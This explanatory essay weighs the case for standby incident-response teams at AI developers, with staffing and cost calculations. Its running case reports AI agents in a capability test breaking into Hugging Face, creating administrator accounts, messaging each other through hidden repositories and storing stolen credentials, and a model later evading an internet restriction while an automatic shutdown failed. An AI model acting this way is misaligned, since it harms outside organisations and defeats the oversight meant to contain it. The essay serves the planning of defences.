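# Standby incident-response staff at AI developers and the pressure to cut them

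## What incident responders do and why some are paid to wait

An AI developer is a company that trains and runs the most capable general-purpose AI models. Occasionally it has an incident, in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, or acts outside its authorisation, and someone must intervene. Incident response is the work of detecting, assessing, containing and reporting such events, and fixing what went wrong. Some responders spend much of their time waiting for an incident. In a quiet year they look like a waste of money, and organisations in several industries have cut such staff, merged them into other teams or given them other work. Whether AI developers should keep them anyway is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what they do during an incident.

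On Sunday 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged unusual account activity on an internal software store. Staff who investigated had no reason at first to connect it with a break-in that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had announced three days before. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders spent the first hours of 20 July shutting down six software containers created by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The agents were OpenAI's own models, taking a test of their hacking ability. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up and disabled 311 repositories the agents were using to pass each other messages. The same day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face.

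Someone with the authority to make the decisions behind those steps had to be awake. They had to work out whether the alert came from a misconfigured account, an intruder, or one of the company's own models, and decide whether to stop the tests before they knew. The files on the outside account were publicly visible, which was a reason to delete them at once, but they were also evidence. The responders also had to decide what they could usefully tell an outside company when they did not yet understand the event themselves.

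### From the first alert to the restart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general guidance on incident response. The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts response into three functions: detect, respond and recover. It treats setting policy and protecting systems beforehand as preparation. Dividing "respond" into its parts gives six stages in all: detect, assess, contain, notify, investigate and restore. The stages overlap in practice, and investigation usually starts before containment has finished.

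Frameworks written for AI models follow much the same order. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) starts with preparation, followed by monitoring and analysis, execution, and then recovery and follow-up. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists several successors from 2025 and 2026, including plans from the think tank RAND and from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. His own framework covers only catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly or impossible. It also leaves out detection and verification, so it offers little help to an engineer trying to interpret a puzzling alert. Practical instructions still seem scarce, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists AI incident-response playbooks as work that organisations could still take up.

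Detection depends on logs and on people or software reading them. Nelson and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of networks, machines, staff activity and outside providers, with software filtering events down to a number that people can review. An AI developer also has logs of what a model wrote as it reasoned and which commands it then issued. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had software reading such reasoning in many training runs but not in the tests where the July trouble arose. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had since used hindsight to improve its monitoring of exactly this kind of behaviour.

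Developers can also use stored logs to discover incidents later that triggered no alert. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found unauthorised access to three organisations' systems only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest case had gone undetected for roughly three months.

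Responders next assess whether the event is an incident and how serious it is. Nelson and colleagues call weighing risk and setting priorities perhaps the most critical decisions in the process, and advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. A security engineer can see that a new administrator account has appeared overnight, but it may take someone who knows the model and its training to judge whether the model made the account and whether other copies are likely to be doing the same. The information also has to reach the people directing the response. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet without permission, one of several warning signs that the company missed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who responded on 5 July to a related outage that had begun the day before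 did not know that the message board existed.

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, and the measures vary in severity. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists several, taken from O'Brien and colleagues: restrict particular users, limit how often users can call the model, remove a feature, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. Those measures suit a model that customers already have. The model behind most of the July activity was for internal research only, so containing it meant halting internal work and locking away the weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model.

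Containment takes authority as well as skill, because stopping a training run discards or delays expensive work and withdrawing a product cuts off paying customers. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. They note that leaders may keep the decision for themselves when critical services are involved, in which case a leader has to be reachable too. Gruetzemacher would settle some of these decisions beforehand with circuit-breakers, automatic interventions like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, but only for accidental failures. If a system actively works around its controls, he wants deliberate, escalating steps, and he insists on removing the threat before anyone lifts the containment.

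Notification requires lawyers to work out what the firm must report and to whom, as well as contacts at the affected organisations. The call to Hugging Face on 20 July shows why the contacts matter. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders had found, and its own investigators had come across the same outside account, so both companies had been working on the same incident, each from its own side. Firms also need to receive information from outside, and Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report that one of the organisation's own systems is attacking them.

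Investigators then reconstruct what happened and look for root causes, keeping records they can later show are reliable. This can conflict with the earlier stages, because wiping a compromised machine may destroy evidence, while leaving it running to watch it may let the damage grow. At an AI developer, investigators must also examine why the model behaved as it did, which requires people who can interpret its training history. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike for the technical inquiry, while METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed the models' behaviour independently.

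To restore service, responders rebuild what the incident damaged and decide when it is safe to start again, which deserves as much care as the decision to stop. After the outage that began on 4 July, OpenAI's security team closed one route to administrator access, rebuilt the software store and let the cybersecurity tests resume. Agents in the resumed tests then broke into Hugging Face. After the second round, OpenAI began readmitting work one workload at a time, under new restrictions.

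### Four jobs that news reports run together

Headlines about disbanded "AI safety teams" mostly concern people whose main job is something other than incident response, such as alignment research. Alignment researchers spend years developing methods to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2023, for example, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the problem of supervising systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that June.

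A risk-assessment team tests models for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigned its Preparedness team to research, evaluate, monitor and forecast risks, and to report regularly to an internal advisory group. The framework describes a group that informs decisions about models rather than an emergency rota. The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

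Routine abuse-enforcement staff look for customer accounts that use a model for purposes such as fraud or malware, and close them. They use similar tools to emergency responders and are often the same people, but enforcement cases come in steadily, so the team always has a caseload to show at budget time. Emergency responders handle occasional events that do not fit the ordinary queue. Between events, they have drills, tools and written procedures to show for their salaries.

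The four depend on one another. The July incident started during risk assessment, when OpenAI was testing what its models could do and what safeguards they needed. A security alert set off the response, and OpenAI now writes that such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's conduct). A company that closes its risk-assessment team can still answer every alert, but the person who answers may have nobody to ask about the model.

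### What it takes to fill a seat at all hours

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, sickness and training take up eight weeks a year, each person averages about 34 hours a week and the seat needs five people. Three seats, perhaps for a security engineer, someone who understands the models and a lead with authority to stop things, need about 15. A half-hour overlap at each of three daily handovers would add about 6% to the staff hours.

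Instead of working shifts, responders can be on call, which means living normally but within reach of a pager. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter whose first version dates from 2015, sets rules for the engineers who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. They spend at least half their time on engineering projects and at most a quarter on call. Two people, a primary and a secondary, are on call at any moment, so a team needs eight engineers, each on call one week in four. If the team is split between two sites in distant time zones so that nobody has to work nights, Google wants at least six engineers at each site.

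| Arrangement | People needed | How soon work starts |
|---|---|---|
| One seat, staff on shift | about 5 | at once |
| Three seats, staff on shift | about 15 | at once |
| Two people on call, one site (Google) | at least 8 | typically 5 or 30 minutes |
| Two people on call, two sites (Google) | at least 12 | typically 5 or 30 minutes |

The eight on-call engineers cost far less than the table suggests, because three-quarters of their time goes to other work. In exchange, the company gives up speed and some capacity to handle incidents. Google's five-minute response time applies to services that users see directly, because a service that promises to be up 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. Capacity also runs out quickly. An incident takes six hours on average, including the repair and the written review, so Google sets a limit of two per 12-hour shift. *On-Call*,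 a later Google chapter, keeps that limit. These rules suit faults in a known service, but they do not specify how many people are needed to deal with a model that is moving through another company's network.

Standby capacity is the people, equipment and authority that an organisation holds ready beyond what ordinary work needs. Organisations pay responders to wait because incidents can move quickly. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Staff who left on Friday evening and returned on Monday morning would have missed all of this. But standby capacity is worth little without detection. OpenAI noticed nothing until the following weekend, and 15 people on shift would have been no help without an alert to act on.

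Responders who sit on shift or carry a pager may belong to a dedicated team or share the duty alongside other jobs. A dedicated team's main job is response, and moving its members to other work requires a formal decision. Under shared duty, staff with other jobs respond when an incident occurs. Google's arrangement is nearer to shared duty, though its engineers' other work concerns the same services. A firm can also move or hire people in after an incident has begun, which is called surge capacity, or pay an outside response company a retainer, which is a fee in advance for the right to call on it. Nelson and colleagues expect many organisations to mix staff with contractors and borrowed help.

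According to NIST's current guidance, a separate incident-response team was realistic in 2012, when the previous version came out, because incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. This runs against the common intuition that quiet years make such a team less necessary. Now that ordinary cybersecurity incidents come often and recovery can take months, the guidance recommends spreading the work across the whole organisation, with specialist handlers still at the centre of the response. AI developers fit neither description well, because their most serious incidents are still few, yet the July one drew in staff from across OpenAI for weeks.

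Waiting is also a risk, which Google calls "operational underload". Engineers whose system is too quiet lose touch with it, become over- or underconfident, and discover gaps in their knowledge during an emergency. To counter this, Google keeps teams small enough that everyone is on call at least once or twice a quarter, and runs exercises, including an annual company-wide disaster drill.

### What AI developers disclose about their own responders

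Readiness is the demonstrated ability to respond within a stated time, which a written plan does not establish. A questionnaire for AI developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists plans and tests as separate items. One item is a documented plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Others are a live emergency drill within the past 12 months and a successful test of rolling a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Developers' published descriptions mostly concern procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting.

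After July, OpenAI added that it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and that the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The person who answers is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because staff don't have to find an executive at night and must justify continuing rather than pausing. OpenAI also plans to specify who decides on pausing, isolating and restarting systems, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

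In its August post, OpenAI does not give the number of responders or a rota, or say whether response is anyone's main job. It says that alerts page "researchers and security engineers", which sounds as if the duty is at least partly shared.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's changes after its incidents. One is a detector that watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it triggers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it blocks the model's action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the first step of containment no longer depends on someone being awake. Anthropic is also seconding 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported. This surge capacity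 is ten times the 15 people needed to keep three seats filled, but it doesn't indicate how many people were on standby before.

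## The case for a dedicated team that waits

Anthropic seconded its 150 engineers after its incidents had ended. People who favour a dedicated team expect surge staff to arrive late, after the harm has grown, and think that moving more people can't make up for the delay. The newcomers may also be out of practice, their emergency access may no longer work, and their usual managers still want their usual work finished. On this view, a company that wants a fast response in year 20 has to pay for the team in years 1 to 19 as well, and should judge it, like a fire brigade, by what it does in an emergency.

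### Why responders need to be ready beforehand

Researchers have measured the effect of delay most closely in medicine. *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1993) estimated that 67% of patients would survive if chest compressions, defibrillation and advanced care all began at the moment of collapse. Survival fell by 5.5 percentage points for each minute with none of these treatments. At that rate, survival is more than 27 points lower when an ambulance crew starts work after ten minutes rather than five.

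In a cardiac arrest, each minute of delay does about the same harm, but the harm from a computer intrusion can accelerate, because each machine an intruder controls may hold passwords for several more. If, for illustration, the harm doubled every two hours, a responder who acted after half an hour would face about 1.2 times the original harm, and one who acted after 12 hours would face 64 times. Nobody has measured a doubling time for harm from AI agents, and this kind of growth stops when there is nothing left to reach. Still, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, so a night's delay can matter a great deal. Speed matters much less if the harm is complete within minutes or builds up over months.

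Skills fade without use, and the best measurements of this again come from resuscitation. Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce (2008), in *Evaluation of staff's retention of ACLS and BLS skills*, retested nurses at intervals after training. On basic life support, 63% passed after three months and 58% after a year. On advanced life support, which involves reading heart rhythms and choosing drugs, 30% passed after three months and 14% after a year. The nurses kept most of their theoretical knowledge, so they would have looked ready on a written exam.

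Practice helps, but it has to be frequent. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned healthcare workers to practise CPR at different intervals and tested them after a year (*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, 2019).

| Practice interval | Share performing excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
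| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, so the 58% is imprecise, though the gap between monthly and yearly practice is wide.

These percentages don't carry over to AI incidents, because CPR has a correct technique and there may be no correct response to a strange alert. But there is some reason to think that incident responders would lose more skill than nurses do. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*, pooled earlier experiments and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones, and an AI developer's responders do almost entirely cognitive work.

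Equipment and access can fail while nobody is using them. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet. Janardhan (2021), who ran the company's infrastructure, explained in *More details about the October 4 outage* that the failure also disabled the internal tools that engineers would have used to diagnose it, and that the separate emergency network was down as well. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The company had held emergency drills for years, but had never simulated the failure of its whole central network.

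AI developers have also had safeguards fail unexpectedly. After OpenAI tightened its controls following the July break-in, a model in training got around a restriction on internet access. The monitoring software alerted staff but failed to carry out the automatic shutdown it was designed to perform, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged that a configuration mistake had switched off some of its protections.

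If an item breaks at random and nobody notices until the next test, reliability engineers estimate the share of time it spends broken by multiplying its yearly failure rate by the number of years between tests and dividing by two. Suppose an emergency shutdown command stops working once every two years on average, perhaps because someone updates the software around it. With yearly tests, the estimate is 25% (the exact figure is nearer 21%). With monthly tests, it's about 2%. The tests may take only an hour, but someone has to run them every month, even in years when nobody needs the command.

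The remaining mechanism is a conflict between duties. Imagine an engineer with an emergency drill on Thursday and a model to finish by Friday. Her manager will see at once if the model is late, but may not learn for years that she missed the drill. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an employer rewards the work it can measure, employees take effort away from the work it can't. One remedy the paper discusses is to put the two kinds of work into separate jobs. James Woodle, a former marine superintendent at the Alyeska oil terminal in Alaska, raised a related worry in testimony about spill response there.

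The conflict is worse during an incident, when someone may have to halt a training run because of an alert that could be false, even though they or their manager must meet the run's deadline. A responder with no stake in the run can make that decision more easily.

The best argument for a dedicated team is that engineers with other jobs have conflicting duties. They can also carry pagers, practise every month and test shutdown commands, but only while their managers release them from their other work. Advocates of a dedicated team expect managers to stop doing so after enough months without an incident.

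### Robinson's argument from nuclear plants and airports

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as having led transparency work on the company's safety team; he was not an emergency responder. He helped draft OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* in The Indian Express.

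Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He told an interviewer in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this worked well for chatbots, but that agents that take actions in the world need much more rigour and redundancy. A company that learns by failing will keep failing from time to time, and the failures get bigger as the models become more capable. If one led to a permanent loss of control, the company would have no chance to learn from it.

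Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, would like AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In the interview he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards should catch the mistake before anyone gets hurt. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that OpenAI and its competitors work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown. He thinks part of the problem is who works there. 爱范儿 reports that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial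 risk control.

Backups can be worth paying for even though they are usually idle. If one safeguard fails once in 100 emergencies and a second, independent safeguard also fails once in 100, both fail together once in 10,000. In 99 emergencies out of 100, the first safeguard works and the second looks useless. The benefit depends on independence, though, and one cause can easily disable both the ordinary route and the backup, as happened with Facebook's emergency network. Two on-call engineers who rely on the same login system don't back each other up if that system fails.

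Robinson's essay supports this reasoning, but it's weaker evidence for a standing response team than the comparison with nuclear plants suggests. According to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", which means prevention, and he warns against relying on individuals to fix things afterwards. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* lists the two changes he considers urgent: AI companies should draw on safety expertise from other fields, and before they build much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that those models behave safely when unobserved. An emergency team could be one of the layers of protection he has in mind, since nuclear plants and airports keep people ready for accidents, but it would act after several other layers had failed.

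The comparison also has limits. Engineers at a nuclear plant can rehearse a long list of known faults in a simulator. AI developers are still finding out how their models fail, so their responders would have to guess which failures to practise for.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its live monitoring. This addresses Robinson's complaint about speed better than his complaint about redundancy, because the recent failure was in the link between the monitor and the shutdown. Some readers online suspected his motives and wanted departing employees to disclose how much company stock they had sold. That may be fair, but it does not affect how many independent safeguards an AI developer has.

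### What the team has to save

The four mechanisms give reasons to expect a waiting team to reduce harm. Whether it reduces harm by enough is a separate question, and the usual way to answer it is an expected-value test. Keep the team if

(incidents per year) × (harm averted per incident) > (yearly cost of the team).

Suppose a hypothetical company employs 15 responders, enough to fill three seats at all hours. Each costs $600,000 a year including overheads, for a total of $9 million. The company expects one serious incident in 20 years and thinks a fast response would avert $1 billion of harm. Averaged over the 20 years, the expected benefit is $50 million a year, more than five times the cost.

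The break-even points are more useful than the $50 million. At one incident in 20 years, the team pays for itself if it averts at least $180 million per incident ($9 million ÷ 0.05). If it would avert $1 billion per incident, it pays for itself as long as such incidents happen more often than about once in 111 years. A finance director who thinks the team is a waste would have to believe that our guess for either the frequency or the savings is too high by a factor of more than five, or that both are too high by a smaller factor.

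"Harm averted" is the amount by which the team reduces the harm from an incident, not the incident's total harm. If an incident would do $5 billion of damage with or without responders, the harm averted is zero. It includes harm to everyone, whereas a company deciding alone may count only the share it expects to bear.

A more serious flaw in the example is that it compares the team with having no responders at all. Suppose the company could arrange shared duty for $3 million a year, and that this would avert $900 million of the same $1 billion. The dedicated team would then avert only $100 million more per incident, worth $5 million a year, for an extra $6 million a year. That makes it a slight net loss, though it had seemed to return five times its cost. To break even, it would have to avert $120 million more per incident than shared duty. Skill decay and conflicting duties matter here because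 they determine how far shared duty would fall short in an incident.

### How many responders to keep

The test above gives a yes or no for a team of fixed size. Inventory theory has a rule for choosing the size, usually taught as the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor must decide in the morning how many papers to buy, and loses money both on unsold papers and when customers leave without one. Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals.

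For responders, the argument goes one hire at a time. Suppose the company has *n* people. Another one costs *c* this year whatever happens. That person makes a difference only if an incident needs more than *n* people, in which case their absence would cause harm *h*. The expected gain is therefore *h* multiplied by the chance that demand exceeds *n*. The company should keep hiring while the gain is larger than *c*, and stop when

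chance that demand exceeds capacity = *c* ÷ *h*.

If one more responder costs $600,000 a year and being one short causes $60 million of harm, the company should hire until the chance of having too few in a given year falls to 1%.

One per cent is less strict than it sounds, because serious incidents in this example happen in only about 5% of years. A 1% chance of being short-staffed in any year therefore means being short-staffed in about one serious incident out of five. The next table extends the example, again with invented figures for how many people an incident needs.

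| Responders employed | Chance that a serious incident needs more | Chance of a shortage in any year | Expected gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3% | $1.8 million |
| 10 | 35% | 1.75% | $1.05 million |
| 15 | 20% | 1% | $600,000 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.5% | $300,000 |

When the team has 15 people, one more is worth exactly what he or she costs. At 20, the company pays $600,000 for $300,000 of expected protection. A company that follows the rule will therefore need help from outside the team in its largest incidents, and it needs a plan for that surge capacity.

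The cost and the harm have to refer to the same unit. If the company counts seats filled at all hours rather than people, each seat needs five people and costs $3 million, so the harm from an empty seat would have to be $300 million to give the same 1%. The rule also treats every missing responder as equally harmful, which is rarely true. The first person who can halt a training run at 3 a.m. is probably worth far more than the sixteenth investigator, so a correct headcount isn't reassuring if nobody can halt a run at that hour.

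### Objections and replies

Critics can object that every number in the calculation is a guess. No AI developer has 20 years of comparable incidents to count, and the rate of a rare event is hard to estimate from a short record. An advocate can also justify a team of any size by assuming a large enough harm.

Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour cutting the team, however. If a company gives equal odds to one serious incident in 20 years and one in 200, the average rate is 0.0275 a year. The expected benefit in the example then falls from $50 million to $27.5 million, which is still about three times the cost. Most of that average comes from the more pessimistic estimate, so a manager who plans only for one incident in 200 years ignores a higher rate that he considers equally likely. The best protection against wishful estimates is to publish the break-even points so that sceptics can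 say which one they find implausible.

Another objection is that a prompt response may avert very little. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a self-spreading program that initially doubled its reach every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. OpenAI's target of notifying staff within 30 minutes would have been useless against it, however many people were on standby. Likewise, once someone has copied a model's weights to computers outside the company's control, responders can't retrieve them.

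This objection is a good reason to automate the first few minutes of a response. It's a weaker reason to do without people, since the July incident lasted for days and gave responders time to act. Automatic controls also fail, as the shutdown that didn't trigger at OpenAI shows, and then someone has to notice and step in. The objection does limit the case for a standby team, because a company should count only the incidents that unfold slowly enough for people to affect them. If those are a small fraction of the total, the expected benefit shrinks in proportion.

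A third complaint, consistent with Robinson's essay, is that the $9 million might do more good if spent on prevention. Suppose a serious incident happens once every 20 years and does $2 billion of harm without a response team and $1 billion with one. The team then saves an average of $50 million a year, as before. Better isolation of test systems could save just as much without a team if it halved the frequency of incidents to one every 40 years. If spending $9 million on isolation could save more than that, the company should buy isolation first.

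The developer should probably pay for the team as well as for prevention. Even if an incident happened only once in 40 years, the team would save an average of $25 million a year and cost $9 million. Prevention makes responders less valuable, but in this example they are worth their cost unless incidents become rarer than once in 111 years. In July, OpenAI's agents found another way out after the company had closed the first, which gives little reason to expect prevention to reach that level soon.

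Finally, responders may not need to sit idle between incidents. Any useful work they do in that time offsets part of the team's payroll. If half of their time goes to work worth what the company pays for it, the net cost of the team in the example falls to $4.5 million, and the break-even point falls from $180 million of averted harm to $90 million. Idle responders also get bored, and good engineers may leave.

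Advocates of a dedicated team can accept responders doing other work between incidents, provided that it is easy to drop. Responders can test emergency logins, write procedures for particular kinds of incident, run drills for other teams and search old logs for incidents that triggered no alert. Finding an unnoticed incident from three months ago is useful, but the search can wait another day if something urgent happens. If a product launch depends on the responders, however, every alert delays it, and managers have a reason to question whether each alert justifies the interruption.

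## The case for shared duty, hired help or automation instead

A response team whose members do other work on most days is already partway to shared duty. Critics of dedicated teams would go further and train ordinary engineers to respond, call in outsiders when an incident occurs, or automate most of the work. Each option replaces a different part of what a standing team provides, and an AI developer could combine all three.

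### Shared duty

The engineers who trained a model usually know best what it can do, which tools it can reach and what will break if someone stops it. A separate team has to learn this from documents or wake an engineer with a phone call. If the company trains the engineers to respond, it avoids that call and gets more responders than it could afford to keep on standby. The argument is familiar in the oil industry, where George Nelson defended shared duty at the Alyeska terminal.

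Suppose a company trains 200 engineers, and one in ten answers an unexpected call at 3 a.m. That puts 20 people to work, whereas a dedicated team of 15 has three on shift at that hour. If each engineer practises for two hours a month, the total is 400 hours a month, or about two and a half full-time jobs. At the $600,000 per person assumed earlier, that costs $1.5 million a year, compared with $9 million for the dedicated team.

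Shared duty still needs a rota and a named lead, because twenty people on a call are not much use if each assumes that someone else is in charge. It also needs managers who let people go to the drills, and advocates of a dedicated team expect it to fail because managers won't. A company can check whether the arrangement works with little effort by recording who attends the drills and sending an unannounced page a few times a year.

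Hugging Face's experience in July gives some support to both sides. The company contained the break-in before OpenAI made contact, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), and it thanked teams from across the company for working around the clock. But the intruders had spread through its clusters over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weaker.

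Elon Musk has bluntly defended making safety a shared responsibility. In February 2026 he reorganised his AI company, xAI, to "improve speed of execution" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*). One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" (repeated in The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted quotes from The Verge's report, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed a dedicated safety department as "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and rocket.

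Musk was talking about safety in general, but his complaint about powerless departments also applies to emergency response teams. A team that must ask permission to halt a training run may reassure people without protecting them. But that is a reason to give the team authority rather than to have no team, as Musk proposes.

Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi (2026), answers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that security, recruiting and quality are everyone's job as well, and companies still employ people to do them. He also disputes the examples, since SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance teams and Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team. The SpaceX teams are the better counterexample, because environmental, health and safety staff at a car company spend much of their time on worker accidents.

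Shared responsibility also depends on how a company treats staff who raise safety concerns. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders. If his claims are true, his managers stopped accepting safety as part of his job once it annoyed them. An engineer on shared duty could be in the same position if the run she wants to halt belongs to her own boss.

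Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, made a more careful argument in May 2024, after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, he wrote that a separate safety team tends to become an internal regulator, and that product engineers start to see it as an opponent and discount its warnings. He cites the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where safety staff had raised the problems that later destroyed the spacecraft and managers did not act. A separate team can also concentrate on compliance and lose sight of larger risks, as he thinks happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He grants that all four disasters had complex causes.

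Ball joined OpenAI two years later to lead a team working on AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). This is relevant to weighing his defence of the company, although he wrote it long before he took the job.

Several of Ball's readers objected in Hyperdimensional's comments. One pointed out that Superalignment was a research project rather than an internal watchdog. Another wrote that the shuttle disasters show the danger of ignoring a safety team but give no reason to think a company is safer without one. A third said a company can have a dedicated team and also make safety part of everyone's work. Ball replied that he wanted safety built into every part of AI development and was not arguing against employing safety staff. His original piece had called some central oversight essential.

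The most practical objection was that closing a team doesn't integrate its work into anything. Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that OpenAI had said its research teams would absorb the work more deeply. Ball cited the company's statement and similar moves at other developers. A commenter asked how he knew that OpenAI was doing what it said, and Ball replied without answering that question. For incident response, a company could easily provide better evidence by showing that each engineering team has named people with hours set aside for drills, working emergency access and written authority to stop things. A company that closes its response team without these arrangements has cut its capacity to respond, even if it describes the change as integration.

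Ball's shuttle examples concern warnings before an accident, when safety staff had to persuade managers. A responder who is allowed to halt a run doesn't have to persuade anyone for at least the first half-hour. The friction he describes could still slow her down, because she needs the engineers to explain what the model is doing, and they may be less helpful after a string of false alarms.

OpenAI's present arrangement for risk assessment falls between a separate team and full integration. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior staff in other teams had taken over the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denies disbanding its Preparedness team. It told ETV Bharat that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report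 to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). This keeps specialists close to their subjects and makes one person answerable for all of them. A company could organise emergency response in the same way, but it would still need to decide who is on call at weekends.

### Hired and pooled help

A company that rarely needs responders can share them with others. Under a typical retainer, the response firm agrees to an hourly rate and a maximum time before work starts. Some retainers cost nothing up front but fix only the rates, so the firm may be busy when the client calls. Under mutual aid, organisations promise to lend each other their existing staff, as neighbouring fire departments do. In an industry cooperative, members pay dues for jointly owned equipment and shared crews. Oil companies use cooperatives and contractors for spills, partly because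 the law requires them to arrange cover.

All three save money for the same reason: members are unlikely to need help at the same time. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance per year of an incident that takes 15 responders. If each keeps its own team, they employ 150 people between them. Now suppose they share a pool of 30, enough for two incidents. To be cautious, count any incidents in the same year as overlapping. If the incidents are independent, the chance of exactly *k* in a year is

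C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* companies out of ten. That gives a 59.9% chance of no incident, 31.5% of one, 7.5% of two and 1.2% of three or more. The 30 people are therefore enough in almost 99 years out of 100. At $600,000 a person, each member pays $1.8 million a year instead of $9 million.

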